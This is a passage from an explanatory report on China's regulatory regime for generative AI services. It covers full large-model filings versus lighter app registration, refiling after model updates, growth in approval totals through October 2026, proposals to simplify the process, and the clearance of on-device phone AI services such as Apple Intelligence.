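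Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that companies might concentrate on business customers or launch abroad while they waited for a result in China. The order of MiniMax's launches fits that description, though the company did not give the filing as its reason. MiniMax signed its first API customer in May 2023 and launched Talkie in June. Xingye, a similar app for the Chinese market, followed in September, just after MiniMax confirmed that it had government approval.

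### When a filed model changes

Developers now release new versions so often that a full filing for each would be a serious obstacle. MiniMax released M1 in June 2025 and M2 in October. A review of M2 at the slow end of Qian's range would have taken longer than the four months between the two releases.

On paper, a company's duties continue after it files. Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers changing and cancelling a filing as well as applying for one. The standard also requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its in-house safety assessment after an "important" update, and to keep the records. It does not define an important update, and its section on updates does not call for a new official test.

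The public lists suggest that companies rarely file again for a new version. According to Qian, the records list families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi also have one entry each, despite several major releases in 2025. The authorities intended the filings for deep synthesis algorithms to track updates, but Qian found that only a few developers had refiled, in 2022 and 2023.

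Officials may have reviewed a new version even if it has no entry. Bit Wise's sources described regular contact between the CAC and companies after launch, and officials could ask to test an update without publishing anything. But if updates usually go ahead under the old filing, the burden falls mostly on newcomers, because an established company can improve its model every few months while a new competitor waits for permission to release its first.

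## The lighter route for apps and the calls to simplify filing

A startup can avoid the large-model filing by building its product on a model that another company has already filed. If it offers the public an app that calls the model through an API, it only needs to register the app with the local office of the CAC. The model's filing does not cover the app. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), a guide from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, describes an unnamed company that assumed the model's filing was enough. Local inspectors told the company to complete the missing procedure.

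Registration covers much more than chatbots. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, Sabio (2026) notes that the list for May and June 2026 includes a songwriting tool from Tencent Music, a customer-service bot from the ride-hailing company Didi, a financial assistant and two hospital services. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures and so has a reason to make them look complicated.

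### What an app has to submit

In Guangzhou, a company applying for registration must submit the same papers as for a large-model filing, except the security assessment report, according to the city government's guide. These include its blocked keywords, test questions, service agreement, privacy policy and annotation rules. The company also provides test accounts with and without its extra moderation, so officials can test the app much as they would test a model.

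Sabio's longer list adds proof of the model's filing, the contract with the model's owner, and an explanation of any prompts, knowledge bases or plug-ins that the app uses. According to Sabio, there is no national checklist, and each company has to ask its province for its current list.

The CAC leaves registration to its local offices. The Guangzhou guide describes a single sequence for both procedures, ending with a review in Beijing, but it may be combining two separate processes. A successful applicant receives a launch number (上线编号) instead of a filing number. Registration replaces only the large-model filing, so the app may still need an algorithm filing.

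No national rule sets a deadline for registration. Sabio advises companies to allow "several weeks to several months", including preparation. Qian's narrower estimate of two to three months for services that use an existing model unchanged is more useful for planning a launch.

### When an app needs the full filing

An app qualifies for registration because officials have already reviewed the model behind it. If the company changes the model, this reason no longer applies. The lawyers and the filing agent mostly agree on when registration is enough.

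| What the company does | 朱 and 吕 (lawyers) | Sabio (filing agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts or designs workflows | Registration is usually enough | Registration may be enough |
| Connects the model to a knowledge base | Registration is usually enough | Registration may be enough, but ask the local office |
| Fine-tunes the model | Possibly a full filing, if the change is substantial | Probably a full filing |
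| Runs an open-source model on its own servers | Full filing if nobody has filed the model | Probably a full filing |
| Calls a model with no Chinese filing | Possibly a full filing | Registration not normally available |

Fine-tuning is the hardest case because the published rules give no threshold. 朱 and 吕 suggest considering whether the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) have changed, whether its abilities have changed substantially, whether the company controls the model independently, and who is responsible for the output. These factors can conflict. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot to sound friendlier changes its weights but may barely change its abilities.

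The row on open-source models matters to any startup that uses DeepSeek, whose models are on file and free to download. If the startup calls DeepSeek's own API, registration should be enough. If it runs the same model on rented servers, Sabio would expect a full filing, while 朱 and 吕 mention a full filing only for open-source models that nobody has filed. Users might not notice a difference between the two versions.

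### Why this helps companies that own filed models

Every app on the lighter route needs a supplier with a filed model. Sabio tells app developers to get written confirmation of the filing from the supplier and a commitment to help with regulators' questions. A slow or unhelpful supplier can therefore delay a customer's launch, and some suppliers also sell competing apps. The customer also can't easily fine-tune the model to make its product distinctive, because that may trigger the full filing.

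Baidu's Robin Li argued in 2023 that China needed a million AI applications but not "100 large models", in a remark quoted by Trivium China. The lighter route encourages roughly the market he described. Baidu would benefit because it sells access to one of the first models to clear the filing.

Competition limits this advantage. Trivium China estimated that by April 2025 about 650 companies had built tools that other businesses could use through an API, although that count mixes algorithm filings with large-model filings. An app developer who dislikes one supplier can look for another, but Sabio warns that adding a new model may require another review of the registration, so changing suppliers could take time as well as money.

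### How fast the totals are growing

China had 748 completed filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). 朱 and 吕 give the totals for the end of April, and 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for the end of June. The monthly averages below are calculated from these figures.

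| Period | Filings per month | Registrations per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | 28 |
| January–April 2026 | 30 | 24 |
| May–June 2026 | 60 | 34 |
| July–August 2026 | 62 | 67 |
| September–October 2026 | 67 | 112 |
| January–October 2026 | 50 | 52 |

In the first ten months of 2026, the monthly average was 34 percent higher than in 2025 for filings and 89 percent higher for registrations. Both were below their 2025 pace through April, so all of the growth came after that.

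In April the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI apps, with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. The campaign could explain much of the rise in registrations, which grew gradually over the following months, as expected if app owners began applying that spring. It explains the rise in filings less well. Filings doubled in May and June, but a full filing usually takes at least two months, so many of those companies had probably applied before the campaign began. A growing number of AI products or faster work by officials could also have raised both figures.

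### Why the totals give no pass rate or waiting time

The CAC publishes only completed filings and registrations, not the number of applications that officials turned back, which is also needed to calculate a pass rate. The 133 filings completed in September and October would mean a pass rate of 95 percent if officials had decided 140 applications, but 44 percent if they had decided 300.

If the queue is fairly stable, the average wait for a filing is roughly the number of pending applications divided by the number completed each month. At 67 a month, a queue of 130 would mean a wait of about two months, and a queue of 400 about six. If applications had tripled, companies could wait longer even though officials were completing twice as many filings as before.

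Some filing agents advertise their pass rates. 森辰智算 (2026), an agent in Dongguan, claims more than 200 clients and a 98 percent pass rate for algorithm filings, which are the easier kind. The advertisement gives no method for calculating the rate, so a client who passed on the fourth attempt might count as a success.

### Who has asked for changes

Public requests from named companies, trade associations or chambers of commerce to simplify the filing are hard to find. The annual March sessions of the national legislature and its advisory body would be an obvious place to make them, because several technology founders are delegates. In 2025 one of these founders, Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360, asked for flexible regulation and some tolerance of "hallucinations", false statements that models present as fact, according to China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025). More tolerance could make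 official tests easier to pass, but the newspaper reported no request about the filing itself.

Other delegates wanted more control. Fu, a reporter for the Finance Associated Press, counted nearly ten who made proposals that March about AI-generated fake news, the spread of AI videos, fraud and infringement. Journalists cover only some of the proposals at these sessions, so a delegate may have raised the filing without the press reporting it.

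Companies have good reasons not to complain publicly. A developer that criticises the CAC will need its approval for the next product, and large companies can raise problems privately, for instance while helping to draft a standard. Companies that already have filings may see some benefit in a process that slows down new competitors. No company has cited any of these reasons. Still, the Hangzhou employee who described an unexplained failure would speak only anonymously, so the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that companies are satisfied.

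Legal scholars have been more specific, although they write mainly about the algorithm filing. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* proposes requiring officials to tell companies what to correct. Extending that requirement to the large-model filing would address the Hangzhou employee's complaint. The article also calls for review standards that vary by class of algorithm, flexible filing periods and data sharing between departments, which could spare companies from submitting the same information twice.

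It also proposes a system of "notice and commitment", in which officials would state the conditions, the company would promise that it met them, and officials would rely largely on later checks. This could work for a simple app, but it would be hard to combine with the current filing for large models, in which officials test the model before launch rather than rely on the company's word.

刘, who was a master's student when he wrote his article on the algorithm filing, also wants risk tiers. High-risk algorithms and those with a strong effect on the public interest would need a filing, while algorithms with little connection to the public interest could be exempt. Officials would accept a company's own assessment if it was good enough. But his plan would also increase the work for some companies, because he calls for strict review before launch and would require advance permission for some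 uses of generative AI, such as film-making.

In a draft AI law from March 2024, which 刘 cites, a group of scholars proposed deadlines for filing. Providers of "key" AI would file within seven working days of learning that officials had put them in that category, and the authority would have thirty working days to complete the filing or ask for more material. Because the authority could ask for more, the thirty-day deadline would not limit the total wait. A similar limit on the algorithm filing has not prevented longer waits.

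None of these three proposals would have provinces recognise one another's decisions. Such recognition could be useful for registration, since each local office sets its own list of documents.

### What the regulator promised

In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and "reduce compliance costs for enterprises", according to Bit Wise. He also promised better safety standards, including for sorting services into classes and grades. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed had already heard that the overstretched agency was considering risk tiers. The agency had relaxed its security assessments of data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with those applications either.

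In an interview reported in Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024), Zhuang said that filed models had more than 600 million registered users and promised to advance security control along with the industry. He did not suggest giving up review. The number of users is an obvious reason for officials to check a service before it opens, but a weaker reason to give a small startup's first app the same review as a national chatbot.

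Registration is the clearest simplification so far. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the year-end totals gives 105 registrations by the end of 2024, so the route was in use within five months of Zhuang's promise. It may have existed before then, and the CAC has not described it as a response to companies' complaints.

The route also sorts services by who controls the model rather than by risk. A hospital's app can register if it calls a filed model unchanged, while a company that trains its own model to write birthday poems for the public would normally need the full filing. The 2025 safety standard reduced some guesswork, but the large-model filing still has no published deadline, and no published rule requires officials to explain a failed test in writing.

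Local offices in Beijing and Guangdong give filing advice by phone. Beijing's line, which also handles applications, is open four and a half hours each working day, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The city had completed 325 filings by 28 October 2026, about a quarter of the national total. Guangdong requires callers to give basic information about the company that wants to file, which might discourage a company from calling if it has already launched a product and is unsure whether it broke the rules.

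### Phones and AI companions

On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on smartphones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that these were the first models made specifically for phones that the agency had cleared. English reports such as MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) described the services as "registered", but 经济参考报's *“Apple智能”等7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) used 备案, the Chinese term for the full filing.

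Apple's case suggests that the lighter route may not be available to phone makers even when they work with companies that have filed models. An unnamed source told Reuters that Apple's features in China would use models from Baidu and Alibaba, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026), but Apple has its own filing. This may be because a model stored on a phone doesn't run through its owner's API, or because Apple changed the models or added its own. The CAC has not explained why Apple's case differs.

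Three more phone services, from Honor, Xiaomi and the AI startup StepFun, completed filings on 22 September, as 魏 and 鲁 (2026) reported in *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列*. Xiaomi had also been on the July list, and regulators had approved a Xiaomi model by January 2024. A company that has already been through the process can therefore need another filing for a new product.

In practice, the full filing now covers models that run on phones, which the CAC had not previously cleared. This adds work for phone makers and possibly for the agency's reviewers. The legal requirement has not widened on paper, since the CAC cited the Interim Measures for the phone filings, and those rules make no distinction between a model on a server and one on a phone.

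There is less evidence about AI companions. The CAC's September and October total includes one "human-like interactive" service, its term for AI that behaves like a person in conversation. The Interim Measures already covered companion apps open to the public, so the CAC may only have given a new label to a type of service it already listed. It does not explain in its notice whether the filing now includes additional tests for such apps.
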